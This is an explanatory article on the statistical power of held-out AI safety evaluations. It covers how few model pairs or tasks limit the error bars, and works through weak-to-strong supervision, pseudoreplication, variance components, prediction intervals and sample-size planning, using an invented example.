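# Statistical power of held-out safety evaluations with few model pairs or tasks

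## Prompts, seeds and held-out units

A safety evaluation of an AI model compares how the model behaves with and without a safety method, such as a change in training, a filter on the model's inputs or a second model that checks its answers. Researchers give both versions the same prompts, score the answers and compare the averages. They usually use hundreds of prompts, but the test may cover only three or four models, attacks or tasks, and a method that works on all of these may have no effect on the next one. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real improvement. When the claim extends to models or attacks that weren't tested, power depends mostly on how many were tested, and much less on the number of prompts.

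Teams usually develop a method by trying a version on some models and prompts, looking at the score, changing something and trying again. Everything they consult in this loop is development data. Some of the changes they keep help in general, while others only suit those models and prompts, and nobody can tell which from the development score. So a careful team sets aside held-out data, which it doesn't use while tuning, and scores the finished method on it.

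A held-out unit is a model pair, attack family, task or benchmark that a team keeps out of development so it can test a method on it later. Testing on new prompts of a familiar kind shows whether the method handles new examples of a problem it was developed on. Testing on a new attack family (a group of attacks that work by the same idea, such as role-play framings) shows whether it stops kinds of attack its designers did not work with. Safety researchers want tests on whole new units because a method has to work on models nobody has built yet and against attacks nobody has tried.

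The distinction between training and held-out units can be unclear. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of reward training for judging whether evidence is sufficient, drew its 1,063 training prompts from the same task families as its evaluation. Its appendix lists five claims as the only explicit held-out items.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

Model pairs enter the subject through weak-to-strong supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed it as a stand-in for a future difficulty, that people will have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model plays the human. Researchers first fine-tune it (train an existing model further) on correct answers, which makes it the weak teacher. The teacher then labels new examples, mistakes included, and a large model trains on those labels; this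 is the student. Finally the researchers train the same large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the teacher scores 60% on a test, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. PGR is 0 when the student matches the teacher and 1 when it matches the ceiling model.

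Burns and his co-authors held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks throughout the project. This was worthwhile because the gains from their methods depended on both model size and task. An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. Bootstrapping, which passes the labels up through models of intermediate size, would have seemed more widely useful if tested on chess alone. It helped on chess puzzles, but in preliminary experiments it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, which is predicting which of two answers people prefer.

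### Four pairs, three seeds, 200 prompts

The example used from here on is invented. A team compares a new method of training the student with a baseline, plain training on the teacher's labels. It holds out four model pairs and trains students with both methods on each pair, using three seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one training run, such as the order of the examples. The team scores every student on the same 200 prompts, which gives twelve trained students and 2,400 scored answers for each method. The table gives the gain, the new method's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points.

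| Held-out pair | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Unit-level gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| D | −4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The average gain is 4 points. The data have three levels, with prompts nested in training runs and runs nested in pairs. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describe such nesting as common in advanced AI evaluations. Results from the same run or pair resemble each other because all of one student's answers come from the same weights, and all the students in pair D share the same poor match with their teacher.

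So is the sample size 4, 12 or 2,400?

Biologists have argued for decades over the same question of what counts as N. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of testing whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. A researcher could weigh the brains of one male and one female five times each, or of five males and five females once each. Both designs yield ten numbers, but the first has only one animal of each sex, so it cannot separate the effect of sex from other differences between those two mice. Counting the repeat weighings as sample size is pseudoreplication. Lazic and colleagues surveyed 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, and found pseudoreplication in 46% and correct replication in only 22%.

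They separate the thing a claim is about, the thing an experimenter randomly assigns to a treatment, and the thing the experimenter measures. In the invented example these are the model pair, the training run and the answer. Their rule of thumb is "sample size is where you randomise", which, taken alone, gives a sample size of 12 runs per method. Jordan (2018) objected to this step in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*. One of their designs gives each of several mice both treatments twice, and they count all four measurements on a mouse as independent. Jordan agreed for a claim about that one mouse. For a claim about mice in general, the four measurements share the mouse's genes, age and environment, and treating them as independent raises the rate of false positives. Jordan wrote that "whether a study is pseudoreplicated depends on its scope".

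Jordan's point applies directly here, since the model pair corresponds to the mouse and the seeds to repeat measurements on it. The twelve runs count as twelve pieces of evidence for the claim that the team's method beats the baseline on these four pairs, but as only four for the claim that it beats the baseline on model pairs in general.

### What the choice does to the error bars

The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average. For the four unit-level gains (10, 2, 6 and −2) it is 5.2 points. The standard error measures how precisely the average is known. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent values, which gives 5.2 / √4 = 2.6 points. More pairs would shrink the standard error, while the standard deviation would settle near the true scatter. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error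 of the Mean*, explains this distinction for medical writers, who often report one where readers expect the other.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the study, captures the true average 95% of the time. For the four gains it runs from −4.2 to 12.2, after allowing for the scatter being estimated from only four values. The average plus or minus one standard error is only a 58% confidence interval with three values, as *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out, and about a 61% interval with four.

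The same table of gains gives quite different intervals under the two claims, and a third if the team simply pools every answer.

| Claim | What the calculation counts | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, on these four pairs and these prompts | 12 runs, with scatter measured inside each pair | 2.6 to 5.4 |
| Model pairs in general | 4 unit-level gains | −4.2 to 12.2 |
| (all answers pooled) | 2,400 answers as if independent | 2.2 to 5.8 |

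The last row assumes that the two methods differ in correctness on a fifth of the prompts. Its interval is somewhat too wide for a claim about these four pairs, because it treats lasting differences between prompts and pairs as noise, and more than four times too narrow for a claim about pairs in general.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this double error on real data at the level of repeated runs. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for claims about new problems and about twice the correct width for claims about those 99. After correcting the intervals, they could not statistically separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* also warns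 that methods which ignore the hierarchy in the data may produce spurious significant differences between models.

A company about to release one particular model may care only about that model, in which case the narrow interval is appropriate. Most papers on safety methods make a broader claim, at least implicitly, because methods are meant to be used by other people on other models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as random draws from a larger, unseen population, and the interval for pairs in general treats model pairs the same way. In practice, researchers choose pairs that are available and run quickly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their programming problems, which they took in order of recency. The interval from −4.2 to 12.2 is therefore already an optimistic estimate from four pairs, and it applies to a new pair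 only to the extent that the new pair resembles those four.

### Why more seeds and prompts help so little

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between groups. In the invented example, the groups are pairs. The estimated variance is 25.2 squared points between pairs and 4.5 between seeds within a pair, so the correlation is 25.2 / (25.2 + 4.5) = 0.85. At a correlation of 0, every run would add independent information about pairs in general, but the second and third seeds add less as the correlation rises, and nothing when it reaches 1.

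With R runs per group and intraclass correlation ρ, treating all runs as independent understates the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ. Here that factor is 1 + 2 × 0.85 = 2.7, so the twelve runs estimate the average about as precisely as four and a half runs on separate pairs would. Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.744 between repeated runs on the same programming problem, at a fairly low randomness setting. Averaged over the models, 79.7% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so there was little variation between runs to average out.

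Prompts can cluster in the same way. The reading-comprehension test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. In Miller's analysis, the standard error of a score on it was 0.44 when he ignored this clustering and 1.34 when he accounted for it. The appendix of *Trainable Boundary-Keeping* states that the 40 rated outputs in each condition are repeated generations from eight task templates, not 40 independent tasks, and that the paper's published intervals ignore the clustering.

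The same problem arises in psychology experiments on language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that answers from one model share its parameters and training history, so counting them like answers from separate people inflates the sample size. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan sample size around statistically independent units, not the raw number of observations.

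### P-values, power and the smallest gain a test can see

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the true average gain were zero and every other assumption of the test held. For the four unit-level gains it is 0.22. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this one is not. That does not mean the method has no effect, since the interval that includes zero also includes a gain of 12 points, which would be a large improvement. Nor does it mean the method has a 22% chance of being useless. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list both readings among 25 common mistakes. Such misreadings are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant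 results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies.

Power is a tool for planning a study. Suppose the true average gain is 4 points and the true standard deviation of gains across pairs is 5.2 points. A study of four pairs then has about 20% power, so roughly four in five such studies would miss the improvement. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gain that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For four pairs with this standard deviation, it is about 11 points. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two independent studies with 80% power will both reach significance at most 64% of the time, so even 80% is a modest standard.

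### Why the number of units stays small

Adding 200 prompts takes some computing time to generate answers, while adding a model pair requires more training runs. To compare two methods by PGR, a team must train a teacher, a ceiling model and two students for each pair. If it repeats all four runs for each seed, the invented design takes 4 models × 3 seeds × 4 pairs = 48 training runs, and a fifth pair adds 12.

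Suitable pairs are also scarce. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to search for better training methods and settled on a single pair, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as student. They required the strong model to be substantially better than the weak one, the weak one to beat random guessing, and both to be small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. The first condition matters because PGR divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling. A one-point error in the student's score moves PGR by 0.05 when that gap is 20 points and by 0.25 when it is 4 points.

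Researchers can make more pairs by recombining models, but the resulting pairs are not all independent units. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs built from four weak and three strong models. Each strong model appears in four pairs, so a quirk of one model can affect four results. New benchmarks are hard to make because someone has to write the cases and verify the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues treat verified problems, rather than model runs, as the part of an evaluation that takes the most resources. Two benchmarks of the same failure that share prompts provide less evidence than two independent benchmarks.

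A held-out unit also stops being a fair test once its score has influenced the method. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they acknowledge that this in essence made their test set a validation set, meaning data that guides development. They recommend testing whatever the agents discover on entirely new datasets. A team that revises its method after seeing the score on pair D likewise needs another pair to replace D.

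## Theory: how wide the uncertainty is with few units

The interval from −4.2 to 12.2 points for the four invented pairs came from the scatter of their gains, and that calculation works whatever causes the scatter. But a team deciding whether to use its next week of computing on more prompts, more seeds or more pairs needs to know the cause.

### Three sources of variation

Take one prompt on one held-out unit. A student trained with the new method and a student trained with the baseline both answer it, and the team subtracts the baseline's score from the new method's. The difference is a sum of four parts:

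gain on one prompt = average gain + unit effect + seed effect + prompt effect

The team wants to estimate the average gain, which is the mean over all the units the claim covers. The unit effect is the difference between this unit's true gain and that mean. The seed effect is how much better or worse these training runs did than the average run on the same unit, and the prompt effect is whatever remains. Each effect averages zero over its own population.

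A team with U units, S seeds per unit and N prompts per run averages U × S × N of these differences. The average contains U unit effects, U × S seed effects and U × S × N prompt effects. An average of independent values has the variance of one value divided by their number, and the variances of independent quantities add, so

variance of the average = unit variance / U + seed variance / (U × S) + prompt variance / (U × S × N)

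The standard error is the square root of this. Only more units can reduce the unit variance / U term, because S and N do not divide it. With unlimited seeds and prompts, the other two terms would fall to zero and this one would remain.

Miller found the same kind of floor one level down, with questions in place of units and repeated answers in place of seeds. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. Repeated asking can't cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are on the test.

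Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the standard deviations are 0.15 between units, 0.10 between seeds and 0.5 between prompts. With four units, three seeds and 200 prompts, the unit term is 0.0225 / 4 = 0.0056, the seed term is 0.01 / 12 = 0.0008 and the prompt term is 0.25 / 2,400 = 0.0001. The standard error is then 0.081. The table compares this design with some alternatives.

| Units | Seeds | Prompts | Unit term | Seed term | Prompt term | 95% interval |
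|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 200 | 0.0056 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | ±0.26 |
| 4 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 | ±0.26 |
| 4 | 9 | 200 | 0.0056 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | ±0.25 |
| 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.0056 | 0 | 0 | ±0.24 |
| 8 | 3 | 200 | 0.0028 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | ±0.14 |

Going from three seeds to nine triples the number of students to train, for an improvement of about 0.01. Going from four units to eight only doubles that number and nearly halves the interval. This comparison depends on the variance between units being large, which has to be checked empirically. If the standard deviation between units were 0.02, the seed term would be the largest of the three and extra seeds would be worth training.

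The formula also assumes that every effect is an independent draw, which is often untrue in real designs. Teams usually put the same 200 prompts to every student. If some of those prompts favour the new method on every pair, averaging over pairs doesn't remove the advantage, so that part of the prompt variance should be divided by N alone. In the worst case, where this applies to all of the prompt variance, the prompt term rises to 0.25 / 200 = 0.00125, which is still less than a quarter of the unit term.

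Shared training runs can be a bigger problem. When the held-out units are attack families, a team may train one safer model per seed and run every family against it, so a lucky run raises the gain on all the families together. That shared variance is divided only by S, which in the example would raise the seed term from 0.0008 to as much as 0.0033. The team can't detect this from the unit-level gains, because a shift shared by all units doesn't change the differences between them.

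### Why 1.96 is too small a multiplier

The textbook 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is correct when gains are normally distributed and the team knows the standard error exactly. With four units, the team has to estimate the standard error from only four gains. About one four-unit study in seven will find a standard deviation less than half the true one, which makes its interval less than half as wide as it should be.

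The t distribution allows for this. Its degrees of freedom, here U − 1, are the number of independent pieces of information about scatter. The deviations from the average must sum to zero, so with four units, any three deviations determine the fourth. The thousands of individual answers do not add degrees of freedom.

The next table gives the multiplier for 2 to 10 units and the half-width of the resulting interval, in standard deviations of the unit-level gains. The last column gives the true coverage of an interval that uses 1.96 as the multiplier instead.

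| Units | Multiplier | Half-width, in standard deviations | Coverage if the team uses 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 81% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 86% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 88% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.05 | 89% |
| 7 | 2.45 | 0.92 | 90% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.84 | 91% |
| 9 | 2.31 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 92% |

Adding a third unit greatly narrows the uncertainty, because two units give almost no information about how much results vary between units. Beyond about six units, most of the further narrowing comes from the larger sample rather than from a better estimate of that variation.

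A team can compute the interval from the four unit-level gains and the multiplier 3.18, without estimating the three variances separately. If the independence assumptions hold, the variance among the unit-level gains is on average unit variance + seed variance / S + prompt variance / (S × N), and dividing this by U gives the formula above. The separate variances matter for planning, when the team has to choose between more seeds and more units.

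The half-width of ±0.26 in the worked example assumes that the estimated scatter equals the true scatter. In 95% of studies with the same design, the half-width would fall between 0.07 and 0.46. A narrow interval from four units may therefore mean that the method is consistent or that the four gains happened to fall close together. The calculation also assumes that true gains follow a bell curve across units, and four units are too few to check this. The bootstrap, which resamples the units, avoids that assumption but has other problems with so few units.

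### The next unit

Someone who wants to use the method on a new model may care more about how it will work on that model than about its average over all pairs. The confidence interval for the average doesn't measure this, because it can become arbitrarily narrow even when results differ between individual units.

A prediction interval covers the gain on the next, unseen unit. It combines the uncertainty about the average with the scatter of single units around it:

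average ± multiplier × standard deviation of the unit-level gains × √(1 + 1/U)

In the worked example, the standard deviation of the unit-level gains is √(0.0225 + 0.01/3 + 0.25/600) = 0.162. If the four units show a mean gain of 0.30, the confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.56, so the result is statistically significant. The prediction interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.88, so the next unit could plausibly get worse. For the four invented pairs in the earlier example, which had a mean gain of 4 points, the prediction interval runs from −14.4 to 22.4 points.

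Some of this width comes from not knowing the true average and standard deviations, and more units would remove that part. If the true average were 0.30 and the standard deviations were as stated, only about 3% of new units would show a negative gain, but a team with four units can't know whether those values are right. With eight units and the same results, the prediction interval would run from −0.11 to 0.71. With a great many units it would narrow to −0.02 to 0.62, but no further, because units differ from one another.

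A team can also reason about the next unit without assuming that gains follow a bell curve. It needs to assume only that the units are exchangeable, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) explains informally as being equally likely to come in any order. If the team has seen k units and will test one more, each of the k + 1 gains is equally likely to be the lowest. Ignoring ties, the next unit therefore does worse than all k earlier ones with probability exactly 1/(k + 1), which is one in five with four held-out units. Dobriban uses the same argument to set a risk-score threshold above which a model should decline to answer, because a new prompt's score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores of the prompts already collected.

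Before the team ran anything, the chance that a fifth invented pair would fall below the worst of the first four was therefore 20%. The result does not limit how far below it might fall. It does imply that the chance of a method helping on all k units and then failing on the next is at most 1/(k + 1), because the failing unit would have to be the worst of the k + 1.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than normality, but it can still fail. Dobriban assumes that nobody has trained the model on the collected prompts, and a held-out unit likewise must not have influenced the method. The next unit must also come from the same population as the others. Safety teams usually want to predict results for a newer and larger model, in which case the 20% is no longer exact and may be much too low.

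### Pairs that share models

Nine pairs built from three weak and three strong models are not nine independent units, because a quirk of one model affects all three of its pairs.

Statisticians call such a design crossed. With W weak and M strong models, the unit variance splits into a part that belongs to the weak model, a part that belongs to the strong model, and a part specific to the combination, the pairing variance:

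variance of the average = weak-model variance / W + strong-model variance / M + (pairing variance + seed variance / S + prompt variance / (S × N)) / (W × M)

Judd, Westfall and Kenny derived the general version for psychology experiments in which people respond to pictures or words under two conditions. The people correspond to the weak models here, the pictures or words to the strong models, and the conditions to the two methods. Judd et al.'s 2017 review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, gives the standard error for each common design.

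Suppose the unit variance of 0.0225 splits equally into the three parts, with three seeds and 200 prompts as before. The mean over the nine crossed pairs then has a variance of 0.00625, compared with 0.0029 for nine pairs built from eighteen separate models. The nine crossed pairs are therefore only as precise as 4.2 independent pairs. On the same assumptions, the twelve pairs in *Great Models Think Alike*, built from four weak and three strong models, would be about as precise as five independent pairs.

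The multiplier also rises, because only three models of each kind are available to estimate the scatter. Judd and colleagues use the Satterthwaite approximation, which estimates the degrees of freedom when a standard error combines several variances. Here it gives about 2.7 degrees of freedom and an interval of about ±0.27, no narrower than four independent pairs would give. Treating the nine gains as independent would give about ±0.12.

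Crossing saves computing because the teachers and ceiling models serve several pairs. With a teacher, a ceiling model and two students per pair, nine crossed pairs take 24 training runs per seed. Six separate pairs also take 24 runs and give ±0.17, but they require twelve suitable models, which are difficult to find.

Adding models on only one side also leaves a minimum interval width. With the same three strong models and an unlimited number of weak teachers, the interval would still be ±0.22. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same kind of limit in psychology. As the number of participants in a crossed design grows without limit, power approaches a maximum that depends on the sample of stimuli and may be small. Judd and colleagues plot a case with eight stimuli, a medium-sized effect and 30% of the variance due to the stimuli. By their formula, power in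 that case never exceeds about 20%, however many people take part. Their rule of thumb is to enlarge whichever sample is smaller.

### Are held-out units a random sample?

All of these formulas treat the units as a sample. Statisticians call a factor random when its levels represent a larger population, and fixed when the levels in the study are the only ones of interest. Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether their test materials are random or fixed.

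Language researchers long treated the people in an experiment as a random sample but the words as fixed. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, credit a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark with changing this. Clark argued that words, like people, have idiosyncrasies. Suppose people recognise twenty verbs faster than twenty nouns. Testing more people makes us more certain that these verbs are easier than these nouns, but gives little evidence about verbs and nouns in general.

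Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect and found that tests which generalise over only people or only words can, in extreme cases, give false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. Clark's remedy, a statistic called min-F′, accounts for variation across both people and words, but it is overcautious when words differ little. Psychologists settled on running one test across people and another across words, and believing results that passed both. According to Barr and colleagues, this convention also produces too many false positives when effects vary across people and words.

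They also warn that an analysis has to allow the effect itself to differ between units, as well as their overall scores. In their made-up example, the average person responds 40 milliseconds faster to one type of word, and one person responds 134 milliseconds faster. An analysis that assumes everyone has the same effect can have what they call catastrophically high false-positive rates. A team makes this mistake if it lets model pairs differ in difficulty but assumes that the new method gains the same amount on each, even if the model is labeled "random effects" in the software's output.

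Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that language materials should be treated as random because there are too many possible words and sentences for any list to include them all, so every list is a sample. Any list of attacks is also a sample. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) extends the argument to experiments that, for example, show people photographs of Black and white faces and draw conclusions about racial categories. It demonstrates large biases in analyses that ignore the sampling of faces, and reanalyses several well-known data sets.

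Researchers often match the materials in two conditions so that they differ only in the way under study. If words differ in difficulty, matching removes much of that difference, and safety teams get the same benefit by running both methods on every model pair. Neither removes differences in the gain itself, which is the unit variance in the formula. An obvious objection to including this variance is that words, faces and model pairs are chosen, often carefully, and not sampled at random. *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) reviewed the most common objections and found quite a bit of confusion remaining thirty years after Clark.

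Hand-picked pairs aren't a random sample, which further weakens the general claim. If a team picks pairs that resemble each other, their scatter understates the scatter in the population. Judd and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in face research, where experimenters edit out facial hair and other quirks, which raises power but means the result no longer extends to unedited faces. If a team drops pairs on which the method did badly, the average is biased, and no confidence interval corrects for that. Treating the units as fixed avoids the false assumption of random sampling but gives up the claim about other units, so the reader has to judge from knowledge of the models whether the result will carry over.

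Three or four units are too few to estimate a variance well, and the multiplier of 3.18 widens the interval to account for this. Some researchers therefore prefer to treat the units as fixed, but that leaves the unit variance out of the calculation even though the units still differ.

Ignoring variation between model pairs is the right treatment for some claims, and *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the psychologists' debate, makes the same point about stimuli. One pair on which a method reliably makes the model less safe is enough to refute the claim that it never does, and running more seeds on that pair is the way to establish that the effect is reliable.

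### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Miller's 2024 paper was the first widely used statement of these ideas for language model evaluations. It cites earlier work on statistical power in language processing, but Miller thought the evaluation literature had largely ignored how other sciences analyse experiments. Two of his formulas matter most here.

The paired standard error applies when two models answer the same n questions. The analyst takes the difference between the two scores on each question and computes

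paired standard error = √(variance of the differences / n)

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference between their scores. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third without extra data.

The clustered standard error is the one Miller applied to the passages in DROP. Combined with pairing, it is

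paired, clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations within the cluster)²)

where a deviation is one question's difference minus the average difference. When the deviations in a cluster are unrelated they tend to cancel before the squaring, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. When they all point the same way they pile up, and the cluster counts as a single observation.

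With held-out pairs as the clusters, this calculation is nearly right for a claim about pairs in general, but it understates the uncertainty when there are few pairs. For the four invented pairs, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the 2.6 calculated earlier, because it in effect divides by U where an unbiased estimate divides by U − 1. Miller also uses 1.96 throughout, which is too small a multiplier for four pairs. Together, these give an interval from −0.4 to 8.4, about half as wide as the correct −4.2 to 12.2. Under the bell-curve assumption, such an interval covers the true average about 81% of the time. Neither error is a problem for the tests Miller had in mind, which have between 250 and 1,045 clusters.

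Later work has mostly examined which sources of variation an error bar includes. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 points from seed to seed. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds about 3 points. The seeds affect how a finished model samples its answers, not how it was trained, so this variation belongs to the prompt term in the variance formula, which is small only when N is large.

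*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images and video, shows the opposite case. Scores from three seeds had standard deviations below half a point, but the paper warns against using them to compare models. All three runs used the same questions, so the standard deviations leave out the effect of which questions were chosen, which the paper calls the dominant source of variation.

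The same reasoning applies to any other level. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) separates the spread in scores between languages from the spread between seeds and between resampled test sets. For one translation model, the spread between languages was about eleven times the spread within a language, though much of it would cancel in a paired comparison of two methods.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing. It treats both the models and the prompting strategies as samples from larger populations, and computes how reliable a score would be for any number of each. The calculation uses the full range of plausible variances instead of a single best estimate, which matters because the sample has only three prompting strategies.

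Prompt wording is the source of variation that evaluations most often leave out. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, follows a scheme by Biderman and co-authors that separates variation between questions, between runs and from the set-up, meaning the phrasing of prompts and the method of scoring. It states that its intervals cover only the variation between questions. It cites work by Mizrahi and co-authors in which some paraphrases of a prompt reversed the ranking of models on 15 of 25 tasks. A safety team that uses one prompt template for all its held-out units has a sample of one template. That template's effect on the gain is shared by every unit, so it adds to the error of the average without adding to the scatter from which the team computes its interval.

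## Theory: how many held-out units a claimed improvement needs

A team planning a test starts with the improvement it hopes to show and calculates how many held-out units it needs. Most methods require a guess about how much gains vary between units, but counting how many units improve gives a minimum without that guess.

### Counting wins

The sign test uses only the direction of each unit-level gain. If the new method made no difference, each unit would be equally likely to favour it or the baseline, and the probability that all n units favour the same side would be 2/2ⁿ. The factor of 2 is there because the test is two-sided and counts both n wins and n losses. Five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625, so at least six units are needed to get below 0.05.

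| Units | p-value if the method wins on all | p-value with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.021 |

A single loss raises the minimum from six units to nine, and two losses raise it to twelve.

These are the fewest units that can give a significant result, and a study that small will often miss a real improvement. If a method helps on 90% of all units, the chance that it wins on six out of six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With nine units, where one loss is allowed, the chance of a significant result is 77%. It first exceeds 80% with twelve units.

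A one-sided test, which counts only wins as evidence against the null hypothesis, halves the p-values, so five wins out of five give 0.031. The test is legitimate if the team chose it before seeing any results and would treat a harmful method the same way as a useless one. The second condition is hard to defend in safety work, where it matters a lot whether a method makes models less safe.

Ties don't show which side is better, so the sign test drops them, and the effective sample can be much smaller than the number of units. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied the same arithmetic to AI agents, using tasks as the units. Their test counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. At least six of these must favour the same agent, so with n tasks the smallest gap in accuracy that can reach significance is 6/n. On a software-repair benchmark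 with 48 tasks, this is 12.5 percentage points. Srinivasan and Menzies estimated that 80% power requires a true gap of 20.7 points, after allowing for the fact that real agents each solve some tasks that the other fails. On another benchmark, with 33 tasks, the minimum is 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so no comparison could have reached significance.

### From a guessed spread to a number of units

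The sign test ignores the sizes of the gains. A paired t-test uses them, and its power depends on the effect size d, which is the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the unit-level gains. A first approximation for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is

units needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.85 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Miller gives the same formula for test questions. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 independent questions.

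The approximation works well for hundreds of questions but gives too low a number for a handful of units, because it treats the standard deviation as known. The third column below corrects for this with the t distribution. The last column shows, for each d, the share of units on which the method would measure worse than the baseline if gains follow a bell curve.

| Effect size d | Units by the approximation | Units by the t-test | Share of units with a measured loss |
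|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88 | 90 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 34 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 13 | 15 | 21% |
| 1.0 | 8 | 10 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 7% |

Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of units needed. The four invented model pairs had an average gain of 4 points and a standard deviation of 5.2, so d was 0.77. If those were the true values, the team would have needed sixteen pairs.

Now suppose the team plans a new study. It decides that 5 points is the smallest gain worth the extra training, and it guesses a standard deviation of 5 points, close to what it saw in the first four pairs. Then d is 1, and the team plans for ten pairs. The next table shows what happens if the true gain is still 5 points but the guessed standard deviation is wrong.

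| True standard deviation | Pairs actually needed | Power of the ten-pair study |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 5 | over 99% |
| 5 points | 10 | 80% |
| 7.5 points | 20 | 47% |
| 10 points | 34 | 29% |

Errors of this size are likely. If four gains have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 2.9 to 19 points, so the number of pairs needed could be as low as five or as high as about 120. A team in this position should plan for the larger spreads it thinks plausible, or look for similar methods that someone has already tested on many pairs.

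*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses data from 27 independent runs, called lineages, to calculate how many are needed to detect gains of different sizes. A harness is the program that manages an AI model's memory, tools and calls. In each lineage, a model wrote a harness for playing puzzle games, then revised it twice using its results on five development games. On twenty held-out games, the two revisions raised the average score by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. The changes had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across lineages, so the study could detect an average gain of about 6.5 points with 80% power. Detecting 10 points would take 14 lineages, 5 points would take 47, and 3 points would take 126. All the lineages played the same twenty games, so these numbers apply to claims about new lineages on those games, not about new games.

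The assumed gain needs as much care as the assumed spread. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, argue that researchers usually assume effects that are too large. Estimates from small early studies tend to be too high, especially when the result looked interesting enough to follow up. Gelman and Carlin also object to planning around the smallest gain that would matter in practice, as the invented team did, because the true gain may be well below it. The team can reasonably accept missing a 2-point gain it doesn't care about, but if the true gain is 2 points and the study reaches significance anyway, the reported gain will be too large.

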